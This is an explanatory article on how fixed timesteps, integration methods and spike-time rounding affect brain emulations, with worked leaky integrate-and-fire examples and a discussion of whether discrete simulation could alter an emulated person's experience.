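# Timesteps in brain emulation and whether they could change experience

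## Continuous neurons, stepwise computers and the question about experience

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces what a brain does by reproducing the causes at work inside it, usually neuron by neuron. Researchers have built working models along these lines for worms and flies. Supercomputers now run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, though these are far from being copies of any person's brain. Nearly all of these programs handle time differently from brains. A neuron's electrical state changes continuously, and the neuron can fire at any moment. The program advances simulated time in small jumps, called timesteps (symbol h), and calculates the state of every neuron at the end of each one. A timestep usually lasts between a tenth of a millisecond and one millisecond.

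This raises an engineering question about how much the jumps distort what the network does. It also raises a philosophical question. If an emulation of a person would have experiences at all, could the size of the timestep, or the mere fact that there is one, change what those experiences are like?

### What a neuron does, and an equation for it

Every neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane, called its membrane potential. Input from other neurons raises or lowers this potential, and between inputs it drifts back towards a resting level. If input pushes the potential past a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's potential. The time between the spike and this effect is called the transmission delay.

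A cortical neuron sends up to about ten spikes a second to thousands of others, with sub-millisecond precision, according to Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. They estimate that the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface can produce a billion synaptic events per second.

Most very large simulations use a stripped-down cell, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, built a network on the scale of the human brain out of such cells. With all the input gathered into one term, the equation is:

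C · dV/dt = −g_L · (V − E_L) + I(t)

V is the membrane potential, and dV/dt is its rate of change at this instant. C is the capacitance of the membrane, which determines how much charge it takes to shift the voltage. E_L is the resting potential, and g_L is the leak conductance, which measures how easily charge escapes through the membrane and so how strongly the leak pulls V back to E_L. I(t) is the total input current at time t, from synapses and from outside the network.

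The equation only covers the time between spikes, and a separate rule covers the spikes themselves. When V reaches the threshold V_th, the neuron emits a spike, and V jumps to a reset value V_reset and stays there for a short refractory period T_ref. So a spike in this model has no shape or duration, only a time. In *NESTML*, a paper on a programming language for neuron models, Linssen, Babu and colleagues (2025) class such models as hybrid systems, in which some quantities change continuously and instantaneous events make them jump.

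Dividing C by g_L gives the membrane time constant, which measures how quickly the effect of an input on V fades. A typical value is 20 milliseconds. Without further input, the gap between V and its resting level then shrinks to about 37% of its size in 20 milliseconds, but by only 5% in one millisecond and 0.5% in a tenth of a millisecond. Between spikes, V therefore changes little within one timestep, which is a large part of why steps of this size are workable. Errors matter more near the threshold, where a small error in V or in the arrival time of an input can decide whether the neuron fires.

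### Why a computer advances the equation in steps

A single neuron with steady input doesn't need steps, because the equation has an exact solution that gives the potential at any time. In a network, the current I(t) into one neuron depends on when thousands of others spiked. Their spikes depended on their own inputs, some of which trace back to the first neuron. No formula covers all these interactions, so a program has to work out earlier events before it can work out later ones.

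In the general method Linssen and colleagues describe, a simulator integrates the continuous equations up to the next event, processes the event, checks conditions such as whether V has passed the threshold, and repeats. An event-driven program jumps from one event to the next, while a fixed-step program always advances by the same interval h. At each step, the fixed-step program delivers the spikes that are due, computes every neuron's potential at time t + h from its state at time t, resets the neurons that have crossed the threshold, and stores their spikes for later delivery. The exact order varies between simulators. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron is updated 10,000 times per simulated second. Halving the step roughly doubles the work, so the choice of h trades precision against computing time.

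Most large-scale simulations use fixed timesteps, partly because keeping a sorted queue of events takes more computation as networks grow. In *Petri Net Description of Biological Neural Circuits for Fast Hardware Prototyping*, daCunha, Pena and Turqueti (2026) list fixed-timestep integration as one of the constraints on current simulations and propose a way to describe neural circuits that does not depend on the timestep.

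### The steps that simulations use now

The most complete recent example is a simulated fruit fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the wiring diagram of one adult female's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The timestep is 0.1 milliseconds, the membrane time constant is 20 milliseconds, and every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds, or 18 steps, to reach its target. Without training the network, they coupled it to a simulated body that walked through arenas with walls and smells. The fly reached 95% of the odor sources, but only 18% when they shuffled the wiring while keeping each neuron's number of connections. A model with 0.1-millisecond steps can evidently support navigation, although this comparison tests the wiring and not the timestep.

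Coarser steps are common too. According to *Dynamic neural manifolds for flexible closed-loop control on neuromorphic hardware* (2026), applications typically use one-millisecond steps on SpiNNaker 2, a computer whose chips are designed to run spiking neurons. The Digital Brain, a model with 86 billion neurons, also uses one-millisecond steps. Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* and fitted it to brain scans of a member of their team. The table lists it alongside some older runs from the survey in Lu, Zeng and colleagues.

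| Simulation | Neurons | Timestep | Computing time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-scale cerebellum, Shoubu supercomputer | 1 billion | 1 ms | 0.783 s |
| Large network, K computer | 6.04 billion | 0.1 ms | 322 s |
| Network with macaque-based wiring, Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 1 ms | 388 s |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 0.1 ms | 416 s |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 1 ms | 65 to 118.8 s |

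These simulations show no sign of timesteps getting finer as computers get bigger. Builders have used much of the extra computing power to simulate more neurons and synapses. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain. Unlike the Digital Brain, it includes transmission delays, which it counts in whole timesteps. The delays range from 1 to 354 steps, with an average of about 76 for spike messages between its processors.

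The University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced a model of a whole mouse cortex that runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has only about nine million neurons, but the team used the computer's power to simulate them in more detail than the simple cell above. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that getting such a model to run "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

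### Model time and hardware time

The last column of the table compares model time with hardware time. Model time is the time inside the simulation. It is the t in the neuron equation, and it increases by h with every step. Hardware time is the ordinary time that passes while the computer runs. The real-time factor is hardware time divided by model time. Golosio and colleagues measured a factor of about 15 for a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex, so one second of model time took about 15 seconds to compute. A factor below one, as for the cat-scale cerebellum, means that the simulation runs faster than real time.

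The ratio can also vary. A second of the Digital Brain's model time takes 65 seconds to compute when its neurons fire about 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fire about 30 times. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the speed advantage of Intel's brain-inspired chips grows when neurons in the simulated fly brain fire less often. A period of high activity can therefore take longer to compute than a calm period of the same length, though each step still adds the same amount of model time.

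When a simulation has to interact with the real world, simulated time has to keep pace with real time. A SpiNNaker 2 chip that steers something in real time with a one-millisecond step has to finish computing each step within one real millisecond. This requirement comes from the application, since nothing in the neuron equation refers to hardware time.

### Emulation and mere simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between "simulation" and "emulation", which people often use interchangeably, following a 2008 framework by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In this framework, a simulation matches the original system's outputs given the same inputs and starting conditions, but may produce them differently. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

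Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the actual memory trace or report that there isn't one.

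Whether a timestep is short enough for emulation depends on the "chosen level of biophysical detail". Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including temporal resolution. The lowest grade covers models that don't represent time, or represent only "before" and "after". Next come models that work in hundreds of milliseconds or more, which is slow compared with spiking, then models that match the pace of spikes, and finally models that resolve microseconds, fast enough to follow quick processes inside the cell. The fly model's step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds, puts it among those that match the pace of spikes. If the chosen level is spikes and their rough timing, that step may lose nothing important. If the level includes what happens inside the cell within a few microseconds, the step is far too coarse, and the model isn't an emulation at that level however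 well it behaves.

The timestep is also only one of many simplifications, and often not the worst. In the fly, a neuron called the giant fiber triggers the escape jump. In Minnick and colleagues' model, its signal fails to reach the motor neuron for the jump because the wiring diagram leaves out an electrical connection between the two. A finer timestep would not have fixed this, but the signal gets through once the researchers add a stand-in for that connection by hand.

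### Experience, and three things that come in steps

Experience here means what it feels like to be in a mental state, such as having a toothache or hearing a melody. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report, as technical work on emulation generally does. Defining emulation by causes and outputs doesn't settle whether an emulation feels anything.

Functionalism, a family of views on which experience depends only on functional organization, would settle much of the question about experience. Functional organization is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. If functionalism is true and a set of chips really has the functional organization of someone's brain, then it also has that person's kind of experience. Opponents think that something else matters too, such as the physical material or the kind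 of physical process involved.

The inference from "the computer runs in steps" to "the emulated person's experience would flicker" conflates three largely unrelated kinds of discreteness.

The timestep is a mathematical choice within the model, and changing it changes the model's output, sometimes enough to move a spike or remove it. With a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds, model time goes from 5.0 to 5.1 milliseconds with no simulated moment in between, so the simulation contains no gap for the emulated person to experience.

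A processor works in clock ticks, which are separate from the simulation's timesteps. The processors that ran the Digital Brain tick 1.1 billion times a second. At a real-time factor of 65, each one-millisecond step of the simulation takes 65 milliseconds to compute, or roughly 70 million ticks. A faster chip would compute each step in less time, but the simulated neurons would go through the same states in the same order.

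Philosophers disagree about whether experience itself comes in frames. On the cinematic model, the stream of experience is a series of momentary experiences, like the frames of a film. On the extensional model, a single experience is spread over a short stretch of time. This dispute is about people with ordinary brains and does not depend on anything about computers. A continuous brain might produce experience in frames, and it is not obvious that a stepwise computer would have to.

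Someone who builds an emulation chooses an integration method, a step size, a way of treating spike times and an order of updates, and then runs the result on a particular machine. The question about experience is which of these choices could alter what the emulated person experiences, and how. One possibility is that a choice changes experience by changing function. If rounding makes neurons fire that should have stayed silent, and the difference spreads until the emulated person decides or remembers something else, then a functionalist has as much reason as anyone to expect a change in experience. The other possibility is that experience changes while function stays the same. The network would do everything that matters for thought and behavior just as before, but the experience would differ or be missing because the underlying process moves in jumps. Functionalists deny that this is possible.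 Someone who thinks that experience requires continuous physical change has to take it seriously, even when no test of behavior could reveal it.

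## Choosing an integration method and a step size

Someone building an emulation first has to choose an integration method, which is the rule the program uses to compute a neuron's state at time t + h from its state at time t. Even between spikes, where the potential changes smoothly, a crude method or a long step can make a neuron fire early or late, or produce meaningless numbers.

### Forward Euler on a single neuron

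Take a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a membrane time constant τ of 10 ms and a threshold of 20 mV. Measure its potential from the resting level, start it at 0, and give it a steady input that pulls it towards 25 mV. With V in millivolts and t in milliseconds, the neuron equation becomes:

dV/dt = (25 − V) / 10

This is a good test case because it has an exact solution, V(t) = 25 · (1 − e^(−t/10)). The potential reaches 20 mV when e^(−t/10) = 1/5, at t = 10 · ln 5 = 16.09 ms.

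Forward Euler, the simplest integration method, computes the slope at the start of a step and follows it in a straight line to the end:

V(t + h) = V(t) + h · (25 − V(t)) / 10

With h = 1 ms, the first step goes from 0 to 2.5 mV, while the true value after one millisecond is 2.38 mV. The result is too high because the step follows a straight line while the true curve flattens.

The size of the error follows from the Taylor series, which builds the value at t + h out of the derivatives at t:

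V(t + h) = V + h · V′ + (h²/2) · V″ + …

Forward Euler keeps the first two terms, so the error in one step is roughly (h²/2) · V″. Halving h cuts this to a quarter. But the program then needs twice as many steps to cover the same model time, so the accumulated error only halves. In the example, ten steps of 1 ms leave the potential 0.48 mV too high, and a hundred steps of 0.1 ms leave it 0.046 mV too high.

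It also helps to follow the distance still to go to 25 mV. Each 1 ms Euler step multiplies this distance by 1 − h/τ = 0.9, but the correct factor is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. A factor of 0.9 per millisecond would be exactly right for a neuron with a time constant of 9.49 ms. In effect the program simulates a slightly faster neuron than the one its builder specified. That neuron crosses the threshold at 9.49 · ln 5 = 15.28 ms, an integration error of −0.82 ms. (The program only computes potentials at whole milliseconds, and rounding the spike to one of those adds a separate error.)

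An error of less than half a millivolt shifts the spike time so much because the potential is rising at only 0.5 mV per millisecond as it nears the threshold. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) point out in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations* that the timing error is the voltage error divided by the speed at which the potential is rising. If the input pulled the neuron towards 21 mV instead of 25, the true crossing would come at 30.45 ms and the Euler crossing at 28.90 ms, so the error would nearly double. A crude method displaces spikes most in neurons that only just reach threshold.

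### Runge-Kutta methods

Runge-Kutta methods sample the slope more than once per step. *γ And β Band Oscillation in Working Memory*, a paper on a simulated memory network, gives a common second-order version. Writing f(V) for the slope at potential V:

K1 = f(V)

K2 = f(V + h · K1)

V(t + h) = V + h · (K1 + K2) / 2

The program computes the slope at the start, takes a trial Euler step, computes the slope at its endpoint, and then takes the real step using the average of the two slopes. In the example, the first step uses slopes of 2.5 and 2.25 and gives 2.375 mV, close to the true 2.379 mV. This method is second-order, so its accumulated error shrinks with h² rather than h. The classic fourth-order version uses four slopes, and its error shrinks with h⁴.

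The table shows the results of these methods for the example neuron. The crossing times are taken from a smooth curve through the computed points, so they don't include the error from rounding spike times to whole timesteps.

| Method | Timestep | Slopes computed per ms | Threshold crossing | Integration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 1 ms | 1 | 15.28 ms | −0.82 ms |
| Forward Euler | 0.5 ms | 2 | 15.69 ms | −0.41 ms |
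| Forward Euler | 0.1 ms | 10 | 16.01 ms | −0.08 ms |
| Second-order Runge-Kutta | 1 ms | 2 | 16.12 ms | +0.03 ms |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 1 ms | 4 | 16.09 ms | +0.000015 ms |

When both methods do the same amount of work, computing two slopes per millisecond, second-order Runge-Kutta is about 14 times as accurate here as forward Euler. Builders can also mix methods. The model in *γ And β Band Oscillation in Working Memory* uses second-order Runge-Kutta for its gating variables, which change in complicated ways when a neuron fires, and forward Euler for the membrane potential, which changes almost linearly below threshold.

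### Numerical instability

A method can also fail outright if the step is too long. If a quantity decays to zero with time constant τ, forward Euler multiplies it by 1 − h/τ at every step of length h. If h is longer than τ, this factor is negative and the quantity changes sign at each step. If h is longer than 2τ, the factor is below −1, so the quantity also grows in magnitude.

For a membrane with a time constant of 10 ms, this would take steps of more than 20 ms, which nobody uses. But the membrane is usually the slow part of a model neuron. In the neuron that Morrison and colleagues use as their example, the current at a synapse peaks after 0.1 ms and then decays on the same timescale, so forward Euler is stable only for steps below 0.2 ms. With h = 0.3 ms, each step multiplies a leftover current by −2. A current of 1 unit becomes −2, then 4, then −8, and after 3 ms of model time it is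 1,024 units, although the true current has almost vanished. Since this current feeds the membrane equation, the computed potential soon becomes meaningless too.

Systems like this, which combine very fast and much slower processes, are called stiff. The fast process may matter for only a fraction of a millisecond after each spike, yet it limits the step for the whole simulation. Switching to Runge-Kutta hardly helps, because the limit is still 2τ for the second-order method and about 2.8τ for the fourth-order method.

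Spatial detail makes the limit tighter. Detailed models divide a neuron's branches into short compartments, with current flowing between neighbours. *Solving Hodgkin-Huxley equations using the compact difference scheme* (2013) gives the stability limit of forward Euler for such a branch, and the longest allowed step shrinks with the square of the compartment length. Halving the compartment length therefore requires twice as many compartments and four times as many steps, which increases the computation eightfold.

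One remedy is an implicit method, which uses the slope at the end of the step. The program doesn't yet know the potential there, so it has to solve a system of equations at every step to find it. For a decaying quantity, the implicit version of Euler's method divides by 1 + h/τ instead of multiplying by 1 − h/τ, so the result shrinks however long the step is. The Crank-Nicolson method, also implicit, averages the slopes at the two ends of the step and is usually much more accurate. *NEURONpyxl*, a paper on a recent simulation tool, finds that Crank-Nicolson comes closer than forward Euler to the exact solution for a leaky neuron that receives a pulse of current.

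### Exact integration of linear neurons

For many simple neurons a builder can avoid integration error altogether. The example neuron's distance from 25 mV should shrink by e^(−h/τ) in each step, so the program can multiply by that number:

V(t + h) = 25 + (V(t) − 25) · e^(−h/τ)

Using the factor e^(−h/τ) gives the correct potential at every grid point, whether the steps last 0.1 ms or 5 ms. Forward Euler's factor, 1 − h/τ, is only the first two terms of the series for e^(−h/τ).

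Morrison and colleagues show how to do the same for a neuron with several linked quantities, using a method that dates from 1999. In their model, a spike arriving at a synapse starts a current that rises and falls, and the current charges the membrane. Three numbers describe the neuron's state: a helper quantity y₁ that jumps when a spike arrives, the synaptic current y₂, and the potential V. With τ_s for the synaptic time constant (0.1 ms) and τ_m for that of the membrane (10 ms), they obey:

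dy₁/dt = −y₁/τ_s

dy₂/dt = y₁ − y₂/τ_s

dV/dt = y₂/C − V/τ_m

These equations are linear, meaning that each right-hand side only adds up the three quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. Collecting the fixed numbers in a matrix A and the three quantities in a list y shortens the system to dy/dt = A·y. Its solution is:

y(t + h) = P · y(t), with P = e^(Ah) = 1 + Ah + (Ah)²/2 + (Ah)³/6 + …

P is the matrix exponential of Ah, and the 1 in the series stands for the identity matrix. As long as h stays the same, P is a fixed 3×3 matrix with three zero entries, so the program computes it once, before the simulation begins. At each step, the program multiplies the neuron's state by P and adds the effect of the spikes arriving at that moment. Stiffness isn't a problem, because P contains the correct decay for both the fast synapse and the slow membrane.

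P also accounts for indirect effects within a step. In A, the entry linking y₁ directly to V is zero because an arriving spike affects the membrane only through the current. In P, that entry is nonzero because the spike raises the current and the current charges the membrane within one step. Forward Euler carries the effect across only one link per step, so the potential starts to respond a step late.

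The integration is exact only if incoming spikes arrive at grid points and the neuron does not fire during the step. Even then, the computer's finite precision introduces rounding error. Morrison and colleagues rearranged the update formula and reduced this error from about 10⁻¹² to about 10⁻¹⁵ mV in a neuron that did not spike.

The software that Linssen and colleagues describe generates P automatically for any equations that have an exact solution, so builders no longer need to work it out by hand. For the rest it uses numerical methods, and it can test whether the equations are stiff.

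### Neurons that produce their own spikes

Exact integration stops working when a model has to produce the spike itself instead of adding it by rule. The standard model of this kind is the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, published in 1952. Besides the membrane potential, it has three gating variables, which describe how far the ion channels in the membrane are open. The equation for the potential multiplies gating variables by each other and by the potential, and the speed at which the gates open and close also depends on the potential. So no fixed matrix A describes the neuron, and P can't be computed in advance. Integrate-and-fire neurons have a similar problem when their synapses change the membrane's conductance instead of injecting a current, because each incoming spike changes the coefficients of the equation.

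Hodgkin-Huxley neurons can need very short steps. Azevedo Carvalho, Contassot-Vivier and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation*, simulated the striatum, a region deep in the brain. They first ran a single striatal neuron of the Hodgkin-Huxley type at several timesteps, using second-order Runge-Kutta, and compared its first spike. The spike had the wrong shape at 0.05 ms, began to look right at 0.03 ms, and became more accurate with shorter steps. They settled on 0.005 ms, a twentieth of the 0.1 ms step that many integrate-and-fire networks use. Much of the need for short steps comes from the spike itself, which integrate-and-fire models don't simulate.

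One way to take longer steps is exponential Euler, which updates each variable with the exact exponential formula while treating everything else as constant during the step. With the potential held constant, each gating variable moves towards a fixed target at a fixed rate, so its equation is linear and the formula applies. *Fast recursive filters for simulating nonlinear dynamic systems* (2007) notes that exponential Euler is stable, and more accurate than forward Euler when the time constant is short compared with the step. But like forward Euler, it still responds half a step late to changing input.

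That stability does not guarantee accurate spike times. In *Probabilistic solvers enable a straight-forward exploration of numerical uncertainty in neuroscience models*, Oesterle, Krämer and colleagues (2022) compared several methods on the classic Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. With steps well above 0.05 ms, forward Euler produced numbers too large for the computer to store. Exponential Euler kept running even at 0.5 ms, but at 0.25 ms its first three spikes came increasingly late, by 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 ms. For steps of 0.05 ms or less, forward Euler was the more accurate of the two on average. The timing errors of a stable method with too long a step are harder to notice than a crash, because the spikes themselves look normal.

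The errors can also change what a circuit does. Oesterle and colleagues ran exponential Euler with 0.1 ms steps on a model of three connected neurons from the circuit that moves a crustacean's stomach. One neuron fired 13 times, compared with 17 in a highly accurate reference solution. With different connection strengths, the same neuron fell silent after about two seconds of rapid firing and later started again, while in the reference solution it kept firing. So a step that is normal for integrate-and-fire networks can be too long for more realistic neurons, although a test of one small circuit with a first-order method doesn't show that 0.1 ms is too long for brains in general.

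Splitting methods divide the equations into parts that the program can solve separately, and then combine the solutions. In tests reported in *Structure-preserving numerical integrators for Hodgkin-Huxley-type systems* (2018), these methods preserved the correct pattern of spikes at longer steps than exponential Euler did.

### Noise, and two meanings of accuracy

Some models include random input to stand in for influences they leave out. A simple version adds noise of strength σ to a leaky neuron:

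dV = −(V/τ) · dt + σ · dW

Here dW is the random kick that arrives during the short time dt. The usual way to compute this is the Euler-Maruyama method, which is forward Euler with a random term:

V(t + h) = V(t) − h · V(t)/τ + σ · √h · ξ

At each step the program draws a new random number ξ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It scales the kick by the square root of the step size h because the variances of independent kicks add up. Ten kicks in steps of 0.1 ms then have the same total variance as one kick in a step of 1 ms. If the kicks were proportional to h instead, the total noise would shrink toward zero as the steps got shorter.

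When the model includes noise, accuracy can be measured by path error or by statistical error. Path error is the difference between the computed potential and the true one when both receive the same noise. Statistical error is the difference in averages over many runs, such as the mean potential, its variance or the firing rate. For the equation above, Euler-Maruyama multiplies the long-run variance by 1/(1 − h/2τ). With τ = 10 ms, that makes the variance about 5% too large at h = 1 ms and 0.5% too large at h = 0.1 ms. Small path errors generally keep the statistics right as well, but correct statistics don't guarantee small path errors, because two perfect simulations with different noise have the same statistics and quite different paths.

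The Digital Brain uses Euler-Maruyama with 1 ms steps. When Lu and colleagues compared this with steps of 0.001 ms, the membrane potentials differed by around 5% over one second, and the difference tended to grow in longer runs. They judged this good enough for fitting the model to brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds. That seems reasonable because scans blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons, but the same accuracy may not be enough to make individual neurons fire at the right moments.

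For an emulation of a person, the right standard depends on what the noise represents. If it represents molecular jitter that nobody could have recorded, there is no correct path to match, and matching the statistics is enough for the emulated brain to do something the original might well have done. If it represents signals from parts of the brain that the model leaves out, the original path carried information that matching the statistics doesn't recover.

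### Picking the step

The fastest process in the model usually limits the step size. Quick synapses, channels that open and close during a spike, and short compartments require small steps unless the method handles them exactly or implicitly.

Morrison and colleagues add that a step should not be longer than the shortest transmission delay in the network or the refractory period of its neurons. In their tests, steps below about 0.001 ms did not improve accuracy, because the errors had already reached the limits of the computer's arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, they suggest resolving spike times ten times more finely than the timescale the simulation is meant to study. That is workable for a 10 ms rhythm but harder to apply to an emulated person, because the finest timescale relevant to thought is unclear.

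Published models don't always follow such advice. *Reproducing Polychronization* re-examines a well-known network model whose original code uses a form of forward Euler with 1 ms steps, ten times longer than usual, and warns that this may make individual neurons inaccurate. A shorter step doesn't always fix the problem by itself. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* looks at the same type of neuron, the Izhikevich model, in which the potential rises ever faster once a spike has begun. Integrating with finer steps while still checking for spikes only once per millisecond let the potential climb to values that the computer could not represent. The paper therefore fixes the integration step and the spike check together.

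Adaptive methods change the step size during the simulation. The program estimates the error of each step, often by comparing two methods of different accuracy. If the error exceeds a tolerance set by the user, the program discards the result and tries a shorter step. This suits neurons, which need tiny steps during a spike but allow much longer ones between spikes. In *Design Efficient Exponential Time Differencing method For Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks* (2019), an adaptive exponential method with steps of up to 0.277 ms computed potentials as accurately as second-order Runge-Kutta with fixed steps of 0.01 ms. The same exponential method was highly inaccurate when every step was fixed at 0.277 ms. Oesterle and colleagues also found that an adaptive Runge-Kutta method was the most efficient of those they compared.

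An adaptive method can still give wrong results if its tolerance is too loose. Oesterle and colleagues gave a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron an input just too weak to make it fire. An adaptive fifth-order Runge-Kutta method produced a false spike with tolerances of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, but not with 10⁻⁷.

Adaptive steps are much less useful in large networks. According to *Event- and Time-Driven Techniques Using Parallel CPU-GPU Co-processing for Spiking Neural Networks*, the program has to schedule every neuron separately, and busy neurons spend much of their time near a spike, where steps are short. Adaptive steps suit graphics processors even less, because these processors are fast only when thousands of neurons go through the same instructions together. The paper proposes a compromise with two fixed steps. On an ordinary processor, each neuron normally takes the long step. When its potential rises past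 a warning level, the program discards that step and repeats it as several short ones, and the neuron stays on short steps until the spike is over. All neurons are still synchronized at the end of every long step, which keeps them on a common schedule. In the paper's tests, this method was roughly twice as fast as a single fixed step, but the advantage shrank in networks where neurons fired constantly.

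## Placing spikes on a time grid, between grid points or by events

Even with a perfect integration method, a simulation needs a rule for what time to assign each spike. The example neuron crosses its threshold at 16.09 ms, but a program with 1 ms steps computes its potential only at 16 ms and then at 17 ms. The simplest programs move the spike to the next grid point. More precise ones estimate its time between the two points, and event-driven programs calculate each spike time directly, without a grid.

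### Spikes on the grid

In the grid method, as Morrison and colleagues describe it, the program records a spike at the end of the timestep in which the neuron crossed the threshold and adds it to a buffer at each receiving neuron. The buffer works like a loop of tape with one segment per timestep. With h = 1 ms, a spike with a transmission delay of 2 ms goes two segments ahead. Each segment holds one number, the summed strength of all spikes due at that moment, so 500 spikes take up no more room than one. This makes the method fast, but delays and refractory periods have to be whole numbers of timesteps.

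With exact integration, no refractory period and a reset to 0 mV, the example neuron reaches 19.95 mV at 16 ms, just below the threshold, and 20.43 mV at 17 ms. The program therefore records the spike at 17 ms, 0.91 ms late. It also resets the neuron at 17 ms, so the next interval is also 17 ms, and the neuron fires at 58.8 Hz instead of 62.1 Hz.

This is grid error. When the integration is exact, it always delays a spike, by up to a full timestep. *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics* (2025) derives the same rule for a simplified neuron that charges at a constant rate, where the program rounds the charging time up to the next multiple of h. The rounding matters most for neurons that charge quickly, because it makes up a large part of each interval between spikes.

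Forward Euler gets closer to the true spike time here, but only by luck. Its computed potential crosses the threshold at 15.28 ms, 0.82 ms early, and moving the spike to 16 ms delays it by 0.72 ms, so the two errors nearly cancel. They don't nearly cancel with the weaker input from the previous section, which pulls the neuron towards 21 mV. The true crossing is then at 30.45 ms, exact integration on the grid gives 31 ms, and forward Euler gives 29 ms.

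A builder who looks only at the final spike time can't tell a good method from a lucky one. A neuron with a known exact solution makes it possible to measure the two errors separately, as in this table for the original input of 25 mV:

| Method | Timestep | Integration error | Error in placing the spike | Recorded spike | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | none | 0 | 0 | 16.094 ms | 62.1 Hz |
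| Exact integration, grid | 1 ms | 0 | +0.91 ms | 17 ms | 58.8 Hz |
| Forward Euler, grid | 1 ms | −0.82 ms | +0.72 ms | 16 ms | 62.5 Hz |
| Exact integration, linear interpolation | 1 ms | 0 | +0.004 ms | 16.099 ms | 62.1 Hz |
| Forward Euler, linear interpolation | 1 ms | −0.82 ms | +0.01 ms | 15.286 ms | 65.4 Hz |
| Exact integration, grid | 0.1 ms | 0 | +0.006 ms | 16.1 ms | 62.1 Hz |
| Forward Euler, grid | 0.1 ms | −0.08 ms | +0.09 ms | 16.1 ms | 62.1 Hz |

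Better integration alone would not help much on the 1 ms grid. Both Runge-Kutta methods from the previous section put the crossing shortly after 16 ms, so they too would record the spike at 17 ms. With steps of 0.1 ms, exact integration and forward Euler both give 16.1 ms, though the match is again partly luck. For the weaker input, exact integration gives 30.5 ms and forward Euler gives 30.3 ms.

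*A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics* recommends a partial remedy that takes little computation, called reset by subtraction. After a spike, the program subtracts the threshold from the potential instead of setting it to zero, so any overshoot carries over into the next interval. In the guide's neuron, which charges at a constant rate, this makes the error in the long-run firing rate arbitrarily small. The leaky example neuron benefits less, because its intervals alternate between 17 and 16 ms, which gives 60.6 Hz, about halfway from the uncorrected rate to the correct one. The overshoot of 0.43 mV took 0.9 ms to build up near the threshold, where the potential rises slowly, but it shortens the next interval by less than 0.2 ms, because the potential rises five times as fast at the start.

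### What rounding does to incoming spikes

Rounding affects a neuron's inputs as well as its output. In *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, Brette, Rudolph and colleagues (2007) gave a leaky neuron the same random train of input spikes in an event-driven simulation and in fixed-step simulations with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms. The potentials soon differed slightly because the fixed-step programs had shifted the inputs to grid points. These differences usually faded within a few membrane time constants, but when the input was strong, they could add up until a spike came much later, disappeared, or an extra one appeared. The neuron's long-run firing statistics stayed about the same.

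The grid also erases the order of spikes that arrive within one step, which matters for synapses that learn from timing. In a common learning rule, a synapse strengthens if its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives shortly after. Brette and colleagues describe a case where three input spikes arrive within one timestep and the second makes the neuron fire. The first two synapses should strengthen and the third should weaken, but the grid moves all three spikes to the end of the step, so all three synapses strengthen. In an emulated person, an error like this could outlast the spike that caused it, because the changed synapses affect later activity.

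Mo and Tao (2022), in *EvtSNN*, give a rough idea of the combined effect in a small network. They sent 20,000 spikes from 200 input neurons to 200 output neurons over ten seconds of model time. Brian2, a fixed-step simulator, produced 587 output spikes with 1 ms steps, 519 with 0.1 ms and 511 with 0.01 ms. BindsNET, also a fixed-step simulator, produced 499, 508 and 510 with the same steps. Their own event-driven program produced 511. The counts don't separate integration error from grid error, but they show that, with the same timestep, one program can produce too many spikes and another too few.

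### Spikes between grid points

A fixed-step program can place spikes between grid points without changing its timestep. Morrison and colleagues do this by giving every spike a time stamp and an offset. The time stamp is the grid point at the end of the step in which the neuron fired, and the offset is the time from the start of that step to the spike.

In the example, the program finds 19.9526 mV at 16 ms and 20.4329 mV at 17 ms. It draws a straight line between these values and looks up where the line reaches 20 mV:

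offset = 1 ms · (20 − 19.9526) / (20.4329 − 19.9526) = 0.099 ms

The program gives the spike a time stamp of 17 ms and an offset of 0.099 ms, counted from 16 ms, so the spike occurs at 16.099 ms. If the transmission delay is 2 ms, it reaches its target at 18.099 ms. The program also resets the neuron at 16.099 ms, not at 17 ms. By 17 ms the potential has climbed back to 2.15 mV, and the next interval begins without the delay that slowed the grid version.

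Interpolation removes the grid error but not the integration error. With forward Euler, it places the spike at 15.286 ms, which is further from the true spike time than the 16 ms on the grid, because the two errors had happened to partly offset each other.

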